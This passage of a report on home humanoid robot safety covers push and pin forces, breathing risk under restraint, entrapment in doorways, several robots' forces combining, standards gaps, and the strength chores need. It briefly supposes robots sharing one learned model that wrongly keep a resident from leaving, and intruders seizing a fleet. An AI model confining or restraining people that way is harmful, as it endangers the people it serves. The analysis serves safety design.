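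Heavier robots can push harder before they slip. The table uses the same range of friction coefficients and gives each robot's full weight for comparison.

| Robot | Mass | Push at which it would slip | Full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO | 30 kg | 150–210 N | 290 N |
| Figure 03 | about 60 kg | 290–410 N | 590 N |
| Unitree H2 | about 70 kg | 340–480 N | 690 N |
| Memo | 77 kg | 380–530 N | 760 N |

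Some of these robots have arms too weak to reach their friction limit. But these robots can also push with their bodies by walking or driving forward, so they may still be hard to resist.

Friction also limits how much force a person can resist. An 80-kilogram adult in good shoes can withstand about 390 to 550 newtons before sliding, so an adult much heavier than the robot has the advantage. A 15-kilogram three-year-old would slide at about 75 to 100 newtons, so a robot could push the child across the floor while staying below 140 newtons.

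If the robot braces against a wall or heavy cupboard, that surface supplies the opposing force, so friction and balance no longer limit how hard it can push. The only remaining physical limit is the strength of its motors and structure. NEO's listed lift of 70 kilograms corresponds to about 690 newtons, although 1X does not say whether the robot could apply that much force sideways. The bound of 150 to 200 newtons is therefore reliable in the middle of a room but not in a hallway or a small kitchen.

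Medical practice also suggests that one light robot would struggle to restrain a healthy adult. *Physical restraint within the prehospital Emergency Medical Care Environment*, a review of how ambulance crews restrain patients, reports that restraining a patient usually takes four to six people. This evidence is indirect because the crews are trying not to hurt a patient who may be extremely agitated, and a robot that didn't avoid injuring the person might need less help.

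### What if the robot is lying on someone?

A robot's weight can trap someone even when its motors aren't working. If a 30-kilogram robot rested its full weight on a person's chest, it would press with 294 newtons, more than twice the force limit for lasting contact. If that force were spread over 300 square centimetres, the pressure would be only about 1 newton per square centimetre, less than a hundredth of the pressure limit.

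In many falls, part of the robot would rest on the floor, so a person might need to lift only one end. That takes about 150 newtons if the weight is evenly distributed. Most healthy adults could do that or wriggle out. A small child could not lift it, and a frail person might not manage either. Joints that move freely could make getting free harder, because a limp robot folds when someone pushes it instead of moving in one piece.

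In the closest experiment, *Thoracic weighting of restrained subjects during exhaustion recovery* (Campbell, Dakin and colleagues, 2021), each volunteer lay face down with sandbags equal to 35% of his body weight on his upper back. The load averaged 28 kilograms, almost exactly NEO's weight. The volunteers lay under it for five minutes, rode an exercise bike, and then lay under it for another five. They found it uncomfortable but tolerable.

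After the exercise, the amount of air left in the lungs at the end of each breath kept falling in volunteers who held their hands behind their back or head. Volunteers with their arms at their sides did not show the same continuing decline. Campbell and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that the volunteers with their hands behind their back or head had to work harder and harder to breathe.

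The results are fairly reassuring for a healthy young man who can expect help within a few minutes. All 17 volunteers in the analysis were men under 50, and the researchers excluded anyone with asthma or a diagnosed heart or lung condition. They note that the load might have had a stronger effect elsewhere on the back. An 80-year-old with lung disease could be in danger under a weight these volunteers tolerated, and a heavier robot would be dangerous to more people.

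Furniture can kill a child by tipping over, even though it has no motors whose force could be limited. Talcott and Nesteruk, of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, analysed reports of children killed this way by chests of drawers and similar furniture between 2000 and 2015. A committee working on furniture stability used the analysis to consider children's age and weight, and home robots need the same attention.

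### How long is too long?

The contact limits set no maximum time for lasting pressure. A robot could stay within them while pressing on someone's chest with 139 newtons for its entire battery life, which 1X gives as four hours for NEO. The robot's weight could keep pressing on the person after the battery ran out.

Pressure that is painless at first can still injure someone over time. Hospital staff regularly turn patients who cannot move, because the weight of their own bodies on a mattress can damage their skin within hours. This pressure is roughly a hundredth of the contact limits.

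Zanella and colleagues favour monitoring the energy that passes between a robot and its surroundings. This makes sense for collisions, but it would not solve the problem of a robot holding or pinning someone. Energy transfer requires movement, so a robot holding a person motionless transfers almost no energy to them, however hard it presses.

The most serious concern is that restraint can impair breathing. Tyr, Lindeman and colleagues (2025), in *Incidents of sudden death during restraint of agitated individuals in Sweden*, examined 52 deaths between 1992 and 2024. Most cases involved police officers, and others involved guards, nurses or members of the public. The person had been face down in 90% of cases and had taken stimulants in 69%. Serious injuries were rare, so keeping force low enough to avoid major wounds does not guarantee that restraint is safe.

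Doctors disagree about what causes such deaths. Some have blamed "excited delirium", a supposed syndrome of extreme agitation, but several medical bodies never accepted the diagnosis or no longer support it. Others have blamed restraint that prevents breathing. Tyr and colleagues object that this alone does not easily explain why people who were talking moments earlier suddenly went into cardiac arrest. The Swedish pathologists gave asphyxia from position or pressure as the main cause in 23 cases, stimulants in nine and heart disease in eight, although the circumstances were very similar.

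Tyr and colleagues propose that an extreme struggle raises the levels of acid and carbon dioxide in the blood, so the person needs to breathe up to 80 to 100 litres of air a minute, compared with 4 to 6 at rest. In their explanation, restraint then limits breathing when the person needs it most, and the heart may stop.

Blood tests from 15 of the cases support this idea. The median pH was 6.50, more acidic than the 6.83 to 7.07 found in studies of other cardiac arrests. Normal blood has a pH of about 7.4.

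The researchers acknowledge that their study does not prove the explanation. It has no comparison group of people who survived similar restraint, so it can't show how much lying face down or any other factor raised the risk. Experiments with volunteers have found that lying face down restricts breathing, but a 2020 review by another researcher concluded that the effects were not clinically relevant. Tyr and colleagues reply that those volunteers were healthy and had exercised only moderately. It would be unethical to put volunteers through a desperate struggle and then restrain them, so experiments may never settle this dispute.

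Whichever explanation is right, a force that a person can tolerate at rest can become dangerous after a few minutes of struggling, because struggling increases their need for air. Most people trapped by a robot accidentally would not be in the extreme agitation that Tyr and colleagues consider necessary for their explanation. But someone with dementia who did not understand what was happening might panic, and the robot would put them in more danger if it responded by tightening its grip.

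Guidance on cobots from DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, goes further than the table of limits. It says that designers who cannot entirely prevent clamping should restrict it to the arms and hands. It also lists the lack of a way to get free as a separate hazard. By that standard, lasting pressure on the chest would be unacceptable even below 140 newtons. The guidance excludes household robots, but a maker could adopt both rules.

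### Shutting someone in without touching them

A robot standing in a doorway can keep someone in a room without exerting any force on them, so no contact limit applies. The same is true if it holds the door shut or locks it with a key. Turning a key takes so little force that even a very weak robot could do it.

A force-limited robot could trap a person by accident. It might run out of power in a narrow hallway, or tidy away a walking frame that its owner needs to get out of bed. A technology columnist for Mint was troubled by an AI-generated video in which a woman had to brush past a tall robot in a cramped entrance, and asked what the woman could do if the robot malfunctioned.

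A lighter robot is easier to push out of the way. A person could shove a rigid 30-kilogram robot along the floor with 150 to 200 newtons or tip it over with less, although it might then block the doorway. If the robot were holding a door shut without bracing itself, an average adult could probably force the door open, but a small child could not, nor could many people over 75. Moving a 77-kilogram robot with its wheels locked would take 380 newtons or more, which is too much for most people.

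A robot would be much easier to push aside if its wheels turned freely. On a hard floor, rolling it would take a force of perhaps 2% of its weight, or about 15 newtons for the 77-kilogram Memo, which almost anyone who can stand could manage. Brakes that lock when the power fails would make a robot safer on a ramp but harder to move if it blocked someone's way, so it would need a brake release that people can reach from either side.

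Refrigerators are a useful precedent. Children used to suffocate after climbing into refrigerators whose latches opened only from the outside. Limiting the force of the door would not have saved them, because they would still have had no way out.

The US National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, tested 201 children in a simulated refrigerator fitted with different release devices. The children's age, height, weight and how purposefully they tried all affected whether they got out. American safety rules now require household refrigerators to open from inside with a push of no more than 15 pounds (67 newtons).

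A comparable rule for robots would limit the force a person needs to move one out of a doorway. The refrigerator figure would be a reasonable starting point, but it may be too high for the youngest children, since the two-year-olds in Brown and colleagues' tests pushed with only 48 to 62 newtons on average. The rule also wouldn't help a person whom the robot had locked in. To prevent that, a family would need locks that open from the inside without a key, and a robot with no access to electronic locks.

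### What would help a person get free?

Backdrivable joints mainly help an adult caught by a robot that has lost power, or a child if the limb is light enough. They don't help if the robot's weight is pinning someone or a door is blocked. A buyer can't tell from 1X's figure of 95% for NEO how many newtons it takes to move an arm. A more useful test would measure that force in several postures, with the power on and off.

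**Low mass** is the most dependable protection against a free-standing robot, because an intruder can't change it through software. A robot would have to weigh no more than about 14 kilograms to keep its full weight below 140 newtons. It would have to weigh only about 7 kilograms to ensure that it slipped before pushing harder than an average two-year-old girl. Few useful humanoids could be that light. At 30 kilograms, low mass mainly protects healthy adults, and only while the robot has nothing to brace against.

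**Automatic release.** A robot could open its hands and let its arms yield after pressing on a person for more than a second or two. This would directly limit how long the pressing lasts, which a force limit does not, and it could help people too weak to push the robot away. The timer should keep running if the person stops struggling, because they may be exhausted or unconscious. Tyr and colleagues make a related point about wrestling and judo, where competitors struggle hard but a hold ends as soon as someone yields or the referee steps in.

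However, a bag the robot is carrying also puts a lasting load on it, so the robot would need to distinguish a person from an object. It would drop the shopping if it mistook the bag for a person, or keep hold of a child it mistook for an object. Letting go can also be dangerous. If the robot is steadying someone on the stairs, it should help them to a safe position before releasing them, which requires working software.

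Automatic release also helps little after a fall, because a robot lying on someone has to move to get off them. A separate safety controller could run the timer, but it would need its own sensors and direct control over the motors. The immediate release in the Magdeburg pain tests relied on every volunteer holding a switch.

**An off switch** works only for someone who is conscious, understands what it does and can reach it. A person underneath the robot may be unable to reach a button on its back. Staff in Beijing pinned down a thrashing robot to reach its switch, but someone alone might be unable to do that. DGUV requires enough emergency stops, placed within easy reach. In a home, that could mean a button in each room and another on a pendant, like those many older people already wear to call for help.

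The switch also has to be easy to operate. In Feeney's jar-lid tests, non-disabled people could apply an average of 3.5 newton-metres to a smooth lid 65 millimetres across, but 90% of the disabled people could open a lid only if it needed no more than 0.25 newton-metres. A release handle for a robot's grip should take just as little effort.

A hand may stay clenched without power, so the switch should also release the grip. For someone under the robot, or too young to understand the button, it would be more important for the same signal to alert another person who could lift the robot off.

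## What happens when several force-limited robots act together?

Several robots can each stay within the contact limits and still overpower a person, because the limits apply to each contact and do not cap the total. Two robots that each push with 140 newtons, the limit for lasting pressure on the chest, together push about as hard as an average adult can pull. Four push almost twice as hard as the adult can pull. A healthy adult in an open room could still step out of the way, but a frail person in a corner might not get past two robots.

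### How the forces add up

When robots push a person in the same direction, their forces add:

F_total = F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ

Here n is the number of contacts. The table assumes that each robot makes one contact and weighs 30 kilograms, like NEO, and that the floor friction is the same as before.

| Robots | Combined push at 140 N each | Push at which the group would slip | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
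| 1 | 140 N | 150–210 N | 30 kg |
| 2 | 280 N | 290–410 N | 60 kg |
| 4 | 560 N | 590–820 N | 120 kg |

Average adults can pull with at most about 280 to 300 newtons, and less as they tire, so two robots could outlast many people who could resist them at first.

Low weight also protects people much less when several robots act together. If everyone's soles grip equally well, the heavier side wins a pushing contest, and an 80-kilogram adult outweighs two 30-kilogram robots but not three.

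Robots can support each other too. A robot that pushes hard tends to tip over backwards unless another robot is standing behind it. The rear robot's push may also pass through the front robot's body. The person could then feel 280 newtons at a single contact, although neither robot's motors are producing more than 140. Sensors in the front robot's arms might detect the extra load, but not if that robot is pressing with its torso.

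When several robots press on a person's chest or back, their total force affects breathing. Two robots pressing with a combined force of 280 newtons would apply about the weight of 28 kilograms, close to the average sandbag load that healthy men tolerated for five minutes in an experiment. Four such robots would apply twice that load, which the experiment did not test.

### When forces cancel but the person is stuck

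Forces from opposite directions do not add in the same way. If one robot presses on someone's chest and another on their back, each with 140 newtons, the squeeze is no harder than if one robot pressed them against a wall with that force. The net force on the person is zero, but they may be unable to move.

The same problem arises with contacts on different body parts. The table of limits allows 160 newtons on a forearm and 220 on a thigh, and force on one does not lower the limit for the other. But contact on one body part can leave a person less able to escape contact on another. Someone whose arms are both caught cannot use their hands to pry a robot loose or press a stop button.

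A safety system that added up the robots' forces would have to ignore their direction, because opposing pushes would otherwise cancel out and seem harmless. Even then, the total would not show whether the person could get away.

### One humanoid already has two hands

Even one robot may be able to hold an adult who is trying to pull free. If a grip within the forearm limit can resist a pull of about 160 newtons, two grips can resist about 320, which is more than the average adult can pull. On an open floor, a 30-kilogram robot would slide before it resisted that much, so the adult could drag it along but would still be in its grip. A second robot of the same weight would roughly double the force needed to drag both robots.

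According to IDEC, the 2025 rules for industrial robots also sort them into classes partly by "total mass per manipulator" and "maximum force per manipulator". A manipulator is essentially an arm, so a two-armed robot in the weakest class could presumably exert 50 newtons with each arm, or 100 in all.

### Do any standards add up the contacts?

None of the main standards on robot contact appears to limit the total force that several contacts may place on one person.

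In its 2016 specification, ISO defines quasi-static contact as clamping between a moving part of the robot and "another fixed or moving part of the robot cell". That covers a person squeezed between two robots in the same cell, but not a person pushed by several robots from the same side. The safe-speed formula, as Zanella and colleagues present it, does not account for a second robot either.

The table of contents of ISO's *Robotics* (2025), Part 2 of ISO 10218, has headings for operating modes with several robots, simultaneous motion, adjacent robot cells and the reach of an emergency stop, but none for simultaneous contacts or total force. Hartmann and colleagues group "simultaneous motion" with terms about controls, which suggests that clause concerns how people command the robots rather than how hard the robots press on someone.

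An engineer could still assess several contacts together. The standard has a clause on assessing the risk of contact between "moving parts of the robot application and operator(s)", and one application can include several robots. But the engineer would have to choose a limit for the combined contact.

ISO's *Robotics* (2023) describes how to measure contact force and pressure. It excludes consumer robots, although their makers may use its methods. It also leaves out friction, which largely determines how firmly a robot can hold someone, and gives no method for identifying hazardous contacts. A test laboratory could follow it fully without considering a second robot.

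ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft technical report on machines in general, comes closest to a per-person rule. It tells designers to check each contact separately, but the higher of its two sets of limits applies only to contacts that happen to the same person no more than once a day. For lasting pressure, the higher limit is 43 newtons and the lower one is 22.

If four robots in a building each touched the same resident once in a day, each robot would appear to meet the once-a-day condition, but the resident would have had four contacts instead of one. To comply, the robots would need a shared record of whom they had touched.

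The low force limits may be more useful than the counting rule. Six contacts at 22 newtons each total 132 newtons, less than the robot standard allows for a single contact on the chest. However, the draft exempts lifting from its limits on sustained force, covers only adults and excludes contact above the shoulders. An earlier ISO version listed care and domestic robots among the machines it covered. ISO has since sent the draft back to the responsible committee.

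The entrapment rule in the American standard UL 3300 suits this problem better than a limit on each contact, because it concerns whether a person is trapped. However, it would have to apply to the whole group of robots.

### How many people does it take to hold one person?

Ambulance crews usually need four to six people to restrain a patient. If each person can pull with about 300 newtons, a team of four could exert 1,200 newtons. Matching that would take nine robots limited to 140 newtons each.

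Fewer robots would probably be enough, because crews hold back to avoid hurting the patient. The comparison is also a poor guide to the safety of care-home residents, many of whom probably could not push away even one robot.

### When would several robots act together?

Several robots are unlikely to fail at the same moment by chance. If each has a dangerous fault on one day in 10,000, and the faults are independent, two particular robots would both have one on the same day only once in 100 million days.

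Robots of the same make are not independent, because they share software, updates and often a control service. Reliability engineers allow for this with a "beta factor", the share of faults that affect every unit at once. The chance of a joint failure is then roughly:

P(all fail) ≈ β × p

- β, the share of faults with a common cause
- p, the chance that any one robot has a fault

With a beta factor of 5%, the two robots would fail together about once in 200,000 days, 500 times as often as independent robots would. Adding a third and a fourth robot barely changes this rate. These numbers are illustrative. For a bad update that reaches every robot overnight, the beta factor is close to 100%.

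A shared fault isn't enough for robots to overpower someone, though. Four robots that freeze in four different rooms are a nuisance, but their forces add only if something brings them to the same person.

This could happen through a well-meant instruction, such as a care home telling all its robots to respond when a resident falls. Suppose three of them take hold of a resident who has dementia, and she doesn't understand what is happening and struggles. Each robot registers her movement as a loss of balance and steadies her more firmly, while staying within its own force limit.

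Someone could also cause this on purpose. Prather and Keller warn that attackers could take control of humanoids through their network connections. If one service manages all the robots in a building, an intruder who breaks into that service may gain control of them all.

Robots that run the same learned model may act together without communicating. If one robot mistakenly treats a resident as someone who must not leave the building, the others will probably do the same when they detect her at the door. Disconnecting the network would not stop them, though it would stop an intruder who was controlling the robots remotely.

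For now, the risk is much lower in private homes, since few families are likely to buy more than one robot at current prices. A bad update could affect thousands of households on the same night, but each family would face only its own machine. A care home has more reason to run several robots, probably from one maker to simplify training and repairs. Its residents are also among the people least able to push a robot away, and at night there may be few staff to help them.

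### Ways to limit the total

A cap on the total force per person addresses the problem most directly. The robots would report every contact to each other and ease off when the sum reached, say, 140 newtons. They would have to agree on whom they are touching, measure each force correctly and exchange the readings quickly. If two robots mistake one resident for two people, each may apply the full 140 newtons. The cap also relies on software that might itself be at fault, and an attacker could make a robot report zero force.

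A simpler version needs no communication. Each robot gets a fixed share of the cap:

F_each = F_cap / n

If four robots share a cap of 140 newtons, each may push with up to 35 newtons, or 17.5 per hand if it uses both. Small motors or slipping clutches could physically limit its arms to that force. But 35 newtons is only enough to hold about 3.5 kilograms, and the robot could still push or lean with its body. If the care home buys a fifth robot with the same limit, the five could together exceed the cap.

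**A minimum distance between robots** would let only one approach a person at a time. Each robot could follow this rule using its own cameras, without relying on messages from the others, so the rule would withstand ordinary faults better than a shared cap. But it is still software, and it would prevent two robots from lifting a heavy resident together, which might be safer than using one. Stairs can separate robots physically, because a wheeled robot that can't climb them has to stay on its own floor.

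**A limit on numbers** is the easiest bound to check because it only requires counting robots. The relevant number is how many can reach the same person, so a care home with six robots could keep one on each corridor and lock the spares away with their batteries removed. It could also limit the robots' combined weight. Two 30-kilogram robots together weigh less than most adults but more than a frail 50-kilogram resident.

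Using robots with software from different makers would make a shared fault less likely, because a faulty update to one company's robots would leave the other's working normally. But two makers may buy the same chips, build on the same AI model or connect to the same building network, so their robots may be less independent than they look. Mixing makers would also make a shared force cap harder to run, because the robots would need a common way to report contacts.

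| Bound | What enforces it | Would it hold if an intruder controlled all of one maker's robots? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cap on total force | Software and a network | No |
| Fixed share of the cap for each robot | Motors or clutches | Yes for the arms, if the number of robots stays the same |
| Minimum distance between robots | Each robot's software | No |
| Wheeled robots on separate floors | The building | Yes, unless the robots can use the lift |
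| Limit on numbers or combined weight | The owner | Yes, if the spares have no power |
| Robots from different makers | Separate software | Partly, since the other maker's robots might be unaffected |

A care home would also need an emergency stop that works on every robot nearby, because the button on one robot leaves the others moving. If this stop cut power to legged robots, several could fall on the person they surround, so a group stop is much safer with robots on stable wheeled bases.

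## What would the limits cost manufacturers and owners?

A home robot that could never exert more than 140 newtons could still do most light housework, but it could not carry a full load of shopping in one trip, slide a sofa or lift a fallen adult. The contact limits don't require a machine this weak, because they apply only to contact with people. A robot may pull a jammed drawer with 300 newtons and still comply. How much strength the robot loses therefore depends on how the maker meets the limits. Weaker motors or slip clutches reduce its strength for every job, while a robot that reliably detects when it is touching a person can use more force when it isn't.

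### Which chores need more than 140 newtons?

A force of 140 newtons, the limit for lasting pressure on the chest, can hold up about 14 kilograms. Lifting a load also means accelerating it, so the practical maximum is nearer 13 kilograms, even in the arm's strongest posture. An arm that can exert at most 140 newtons when half extended can exert only 70 when fully extended. If the arm weighs 3 kilograms, it can then hold about 5.6 kilograms.

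Most doors and drawers need much less force. *The Design of Stretch* (Kemp, Edsinger and colleagues, 2021) describes a 23-kilogram wheeled robot with a single telescoping arm. It reports that many drawers and cabinet doors open with less than 20 newtons, and that wiping a person's face takes less than 10. Guidance on Corada, a website about accessible design, suggests a maximum of 22 newtons for opening doors. A spring-loaded door can take about 60.

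In *A novel device for evaluating forces during the dynamic jar opening action* (Carse, Thomson and Stansfield, 2011), younger adults opening a jar squeezed with an average of 95 newtons and older adults with 86. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a robot squeezing a 65-millimetre lid with 140 newtons could apply about 4.6 newton-metres of torque, more than the 3.5 that non-disabled people averaged in Feeney's tests.

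The table combines these measurements with estimates based on typical household weights. Its figures for helping a person sit up come from a study of nursing work, described below.

| Task | Force | Possible with 140 N in total? |
|---|---|---|
| Open a typical cupboard or drawer | Under 20 N | Yes |
| Carry a pan with 3 litres of water | 45 N | Yes |
| Open a spring-loaded door | 60 N | Yes |
| Lift a corner of a 30 kg mattress | 75 N | Yes |
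| Carry 8 kg of wet laundry or shopping | 80 N | Yes, if held close to the body |
| Squeeze a jar lid | 85–95 N | Yes |
| Lift one side of the mattress | 150 N | Not quite |
| Carry 20 kg of shopping | 200 N | Only in several trips |
| Slide a 50 kg sofa | 200 N | No |
| Help an adult sit up in bed | 150–200 N | No |
| Lift a 70 kg adult who cannot help | 690 N | No |

Most of the chores people want robots to do are in the lighter part of this range. *Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home*, a 2019 review of a household-robot competition, reports polls in which people asked for help with washing dishes, folding clothes, opening jars, wiping windows and taking out the rubbish. But it also lists moving furniture as an important skill, and notes that older people need help carrying heavy groceries and standing up. For them, a few heavy tasks may be the main reason to buy a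 robot.

A very weak robot loses much more capability. In *Adaptive Mobile Manipulation for Articulated Objects In the Open World* (2024), a human expert tried to open two real doors, one with a lever and one with a knob, by remotely operating a Stretch robot. It failed all five attempts at each door, while the researchers' own, stronger robot succeeded every time. The researchers attribute the failures to Stretch's low payload.

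Low weight can also be a problem. By Kemp and colleagues' tipping formula, a 23-kilogram robot on a base 34 centimetres wide would start to tip if it pulled a handle one metre up with about 38 newtons. The failures therefore show that a robot able to exert much less than 140 newtons would be less useful. They also suggest that making a robot lighter so that its falls are safer may leave it unable to open some doors, however strong its motors are.

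### Can a robot be strong with objects and gentle with people?

To apply different limits to people and objects, a robot has to identify what it is touching. It could use cameras, a touch-sensitive cover and data on how much force each task normally takes. If a cupboard usually opens with 15 newtons, the robot could stop at 30 and check whether a person or object is in the way.

Researchers are making progress on predicting these forces. In *Hoi!*, Engelbracht, Zurbrügg and colleagues (2025) recorded people opening and closing 381 doors, drawers and other moving parts in 38 indoor settings, partly with a gripper that measured force. They also tested an existing model that predicts from an image how hard to pull. The model's typical error was 0.4 newtons on its original data, 2.2 newtons on the new recordings, and 3.5 newtons in a kitchen with a fridge and an oven.

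Even the larger errors are small compared with 140 newtons, so setting a separate force limit for each task seems feasible. But a low average error does not rule out rare large errors, and the test did not measure whether a robot would notice a child's hand in the drawer.

A robot can pull more gently and still open doors and drawers. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2010 that a robot whose software made its joints behave like soft springs succeeded in 37 of 40 trials on ten doors and drawers.

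The boundary between people and objects is also less clear than it sounds, because a robot can hurt someone through an object. Suppose it pushes a door with 60 newtons at the handle, 80 centimetres from the hinge, while a toddler's fingers are in the gap 2 centimetres from the hinge. The door acts as a lever and can squeeze the fingers with up to 2,400 newtons. A robot limited to 140 newtons could cause this injury, as could any adult closing the door, so a robot with a low force limit still needs to detect people.

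Recognition would have to be extremely reliable. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. Suppose a much better robot mistook a person for an object in only one movement in a million. A fleet of 10,000 such robots, each making 10,000 movements a day, would still make 100 of these mistakes daily. Most would do no harm, because few household movements need much force, but some would happen during a heavy lift.

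Homes make recognition harder. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who points to children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. Cass thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in building systems that learn from such situations.

Recognizing people also helps more with preventing injuries than with preventing the robot from overpowering someone, because an intruder who controlled the software could make the robot treat everyone as furniture.

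A maker could compromise by giving the robot two levels of strength. Its motor drives would normally limit its force to 140 newtons, and the owner would have to turn a physical key on the robot for heavier work. Few chores need more force, so the owner would seldom use the key. But the robot could not do heavy jobs while the owner was out unless the key was left turned, which would remove the safeguard.

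### When the load is a person

The distinction between people and objects doesn't help when the robot's job is to lift a person, because the contact limits restrict the force needed to lift them.

Jordan, Luttmann and colleagues (2011), in *Characteristic values of the lumbar load of manual patient handling*, used a hospital bed fitted with sensors to measure the forces of moving a patient. The upward force peaked at about 150 newtons when a nurse helped a patient from lying down to sitting on the edge of the bed, and at about 200 newtons when the nurse laid the patient back down. Two experienced health workers took turns as nurse and patient. The study did not include patients who gave no help at all, and moving them would probably take more force.

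A robot could split 200 newtons between two arms, keeping each contact below 140 newtons and using broad pads to reduce the pressure. But a robot limited to 140 newtons in total could not supply that force. Neither robot could come close to lifting an adult from the floor if the person could not help.

Human carers currently do this work, and it often hurts their backs. *Evaluation of the Efficacy of a Lift-Assist Device* reports that half of professional caregivers complain of back pain each year, and that moving patients is the task most likely to contribute to their injuries. The review *Occupational physical demands in eldercare workers* includes a study of a Canadian nursing home in which the peak compression on workers' lower spines was about 5,100 newtons when one person lifted a resident and 3,200 when two did. A robot that took the second worker's share might reduce the compression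 by a similar amount, almost 40%.

A family could also use a separate machine for lifting. Jordan and colleagues cite research that found that carers who used ceiling-mounted lifts had safe loads on their spines. Such a lift can be very strong without being able to follow anyone around the house, though the person in the sling depends on it to let them down. A weak robot might fetch the sling and help a carer attach it. This would preserve much of the benefit, but only in rooms with a lift, so it would not help someone who fell in the garden.

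### How much slower would the robot be?

Speed limits could take up more of owners' time than force limits, because they affect every movement near people. The table gives the average speeds, in metres per second, that Zanella and colleagues calculated for the Franka research arm under increasingly cautious assumptions. The second column of speeds is based on ISO's lower force limits for lasting contact, which halve the permitted speed for every part of the body except the face, forehead and skull.

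| Body part | Free to move | Lasting contact, by ISO's method | Trapped | Robot assumes any contact could trap a face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 1.55 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Forearm or wrist | 1.69 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Hand or fingers | 2.21 | 1.10 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Face | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The last column also uses ISO's simpler estimate of the arm's mass. A robot limited by all these cautious assumptions has to move about 95% more slowly than one that only has to allow for contact with a free hand. Zanella and colleagues conclude that a robot able to recognise people's body parts and surroundings could often move more than ten times faster. Most factories still use fixed, cautious limits, partly because the sensing technology is immature and partly because small firms prefer simple systems.

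If a robot puts away 40 items from a dishwasher and its hand travels two metres for each, the movement alone takes 52 seconds at 1.55 metres per second but more than 13 minutes at 0.10. An owner who is at work may not mind the delay. The robot could also speed up in an empty room, and detecting whether anyone is there is easier than working out which part of a person's body it might hit.

Today's home robots are slow for reasons other than safety limits. At an early press trial described by SMARTmania, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, even though a person was controlling it remotely. Safety speed limits would matter more as robots became more skilful.

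Data from factories suggest that robots working near people can still save time. Zanella and colleagues cite research in which teams of people and robots completed a work cycle in as little as half the time all-human teams took. These figures don't show how much faster the mixed teams would have been without force limits.

Slowing down also makes output less predictable. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes safety-related downtime as a major source of uncertainty in cobots' cycle times. These delays are expensive on an assembly line, where other machines may have to wait, but at home they usually just make a chore such as laundry take a little longer.

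### What would it cost to build, test and insure the robots?

Lower strength can make a robot cheaper. Kemp and colleagues kept the demands on the motors of the robot Stretch low because stronger motors add weight, complexity and cost. They list Stretch at about $20,000, compared with about $56,000 for a 70-kilogram robot, $100,000 for a 113-kilogram robot and $400,000 for a 220-kilogram robot. The robots also differed in many other ways, so these prices don't show how much weaker motors saved.

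Building a robot that is both strong and gentle is harder. 1X (2026) makes its own motors, transmissions, batteries and soft parts at a factory in Hayward, California, with more than 200 employees. It argues that in-house production makes its NEO robot safer and lets engineers improve it faster. But 1X has to pay for the factory and specialised equipment before it earns much from sales.

A smaller company may be able to build a force-limited humanoid for less. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss firm, says it built its AIR humanoid in nine months for a fraction of what its competitors spent. AIR has wheels and light, tendon-driven arms, with the motors in its torso, and the company designed it under ISO/TS 15066. But AIR is for factories, and the company's announcement gives neither a price nor a maximum force.

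Testing adds a cost per robot that depends heavily on how many robots a company sells. Kirschner and colleagues needed nearly an hour to find a safe speed for one contact position and one body part. At that rate, testing 50 positions against 12 body regions would take about 600 hours. If a laboratory charged $200 an hour, the bill would be $120,000, or $12 per robot for a company that sold 10,000 and $1,200 per robot for one that sold 100. A company might have to repeat many of the tests after changing the arm or its cover.

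Liability costs are harder to estimate. The lawyer writing on Mondaq expects the first lawsuit over a serious injury from a home robot to resemble the early cases about Tesla's Autopilot, with long disputes over data and whether the owner misused the product. Suppliers of the robot's AI model, chips or motors could also face claims. A documented physical limit would help settle whether the robot could have exerted the force that caused the injury.

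Insurance may not cover everything. According to one lawyer, a homeowner's policy might pay if the robot injures a visitor, but a manufacturer's policy may not have been written for a product that keeps learning after it is sold. Insurers call this "silent AI" coverage because they and their customers haven't settled whether the policy applies. The lawyer expects insurers to examine companies more closely at renewal and advises manufacturers to keep rigorous records of their safety tests.

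A rough calculation shows why the injury rate matters. Suppose each serious injury costs the maker $500,000 in compensation and legal fees. At one injury a year for every 10,000 robots, the maker would need $50 per robot per year to cover it. At one for every 330, it would need about $1,500, a quarter of what a NEO subscriber pays in a year. Even if a thousand robots worked for a year without a serious injury, the true rate could still be that high.

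### What do the orders for NEO show?

There is demand for a light home robot. 1X says it sold its entire first-year production capacity of NEO, more than 10,000 robots, within five days of launch. A subscription at $499 a month would cost as much as the $20,000 purchase price after about 40 months.

Customers may not have paid most of that money yet. Market Business News reported in October 2026 that the order page asked for a refundable $200 deposit. If all 10,000 customers paid only the deposit, 1X would have received $2 million of a possible $200 million. Some customers may cancel before their robots arrive.

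1X announced the start of full-scale production in April 2026, with the first robots going to its own laboratory and home tests. It said the factory could make 10,000 robots a year and planned to reach more than 100,000 by the end of 2027. In October, Market Business News still described the schedule for American deliveries, due to begin in 2026, as a plan rather than evidence of widespread home use.

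The orders also don't show that people would buy a robot limited to 140 newtons. NEO's advertised lift takes almost five times that force. Its customers chose a light robot with a soft body, but they may also have wanted its strength.

A company that voluntarily adopted strict limits could lose customers who need heavy lifting to rivals such as Figure, whose robot has a listed payload of 20 kilograms. A legal limit would remove much of this disadvantage by applying to every company in the market. Competition doesn't always favour stronger robots, though. Unitree's R1, whose arms can hold only about 2 kilograms, costs $4,900, a quarter of NEO's price. Pressure to release products quickly may discourage spending on safety, as Robert Gruendel alleges happened at Figure, which denies his claims.

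### Strict limits or stronger robots?

Supporters of strict limits can point out that most household tasks need far less than 140 newtons. Owners could divide the shopping into smaller loads and ask a neighbour to help move the sofa. Brad Porter, who runs a company called Cobot, makes a similar argument in the Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. He says Cobot's wheeled robots, which push hospital carts and sort parts, don't need much energy for their work. They do a narrower range of jobs than a home humanoid, but many household chores are no more demanding.

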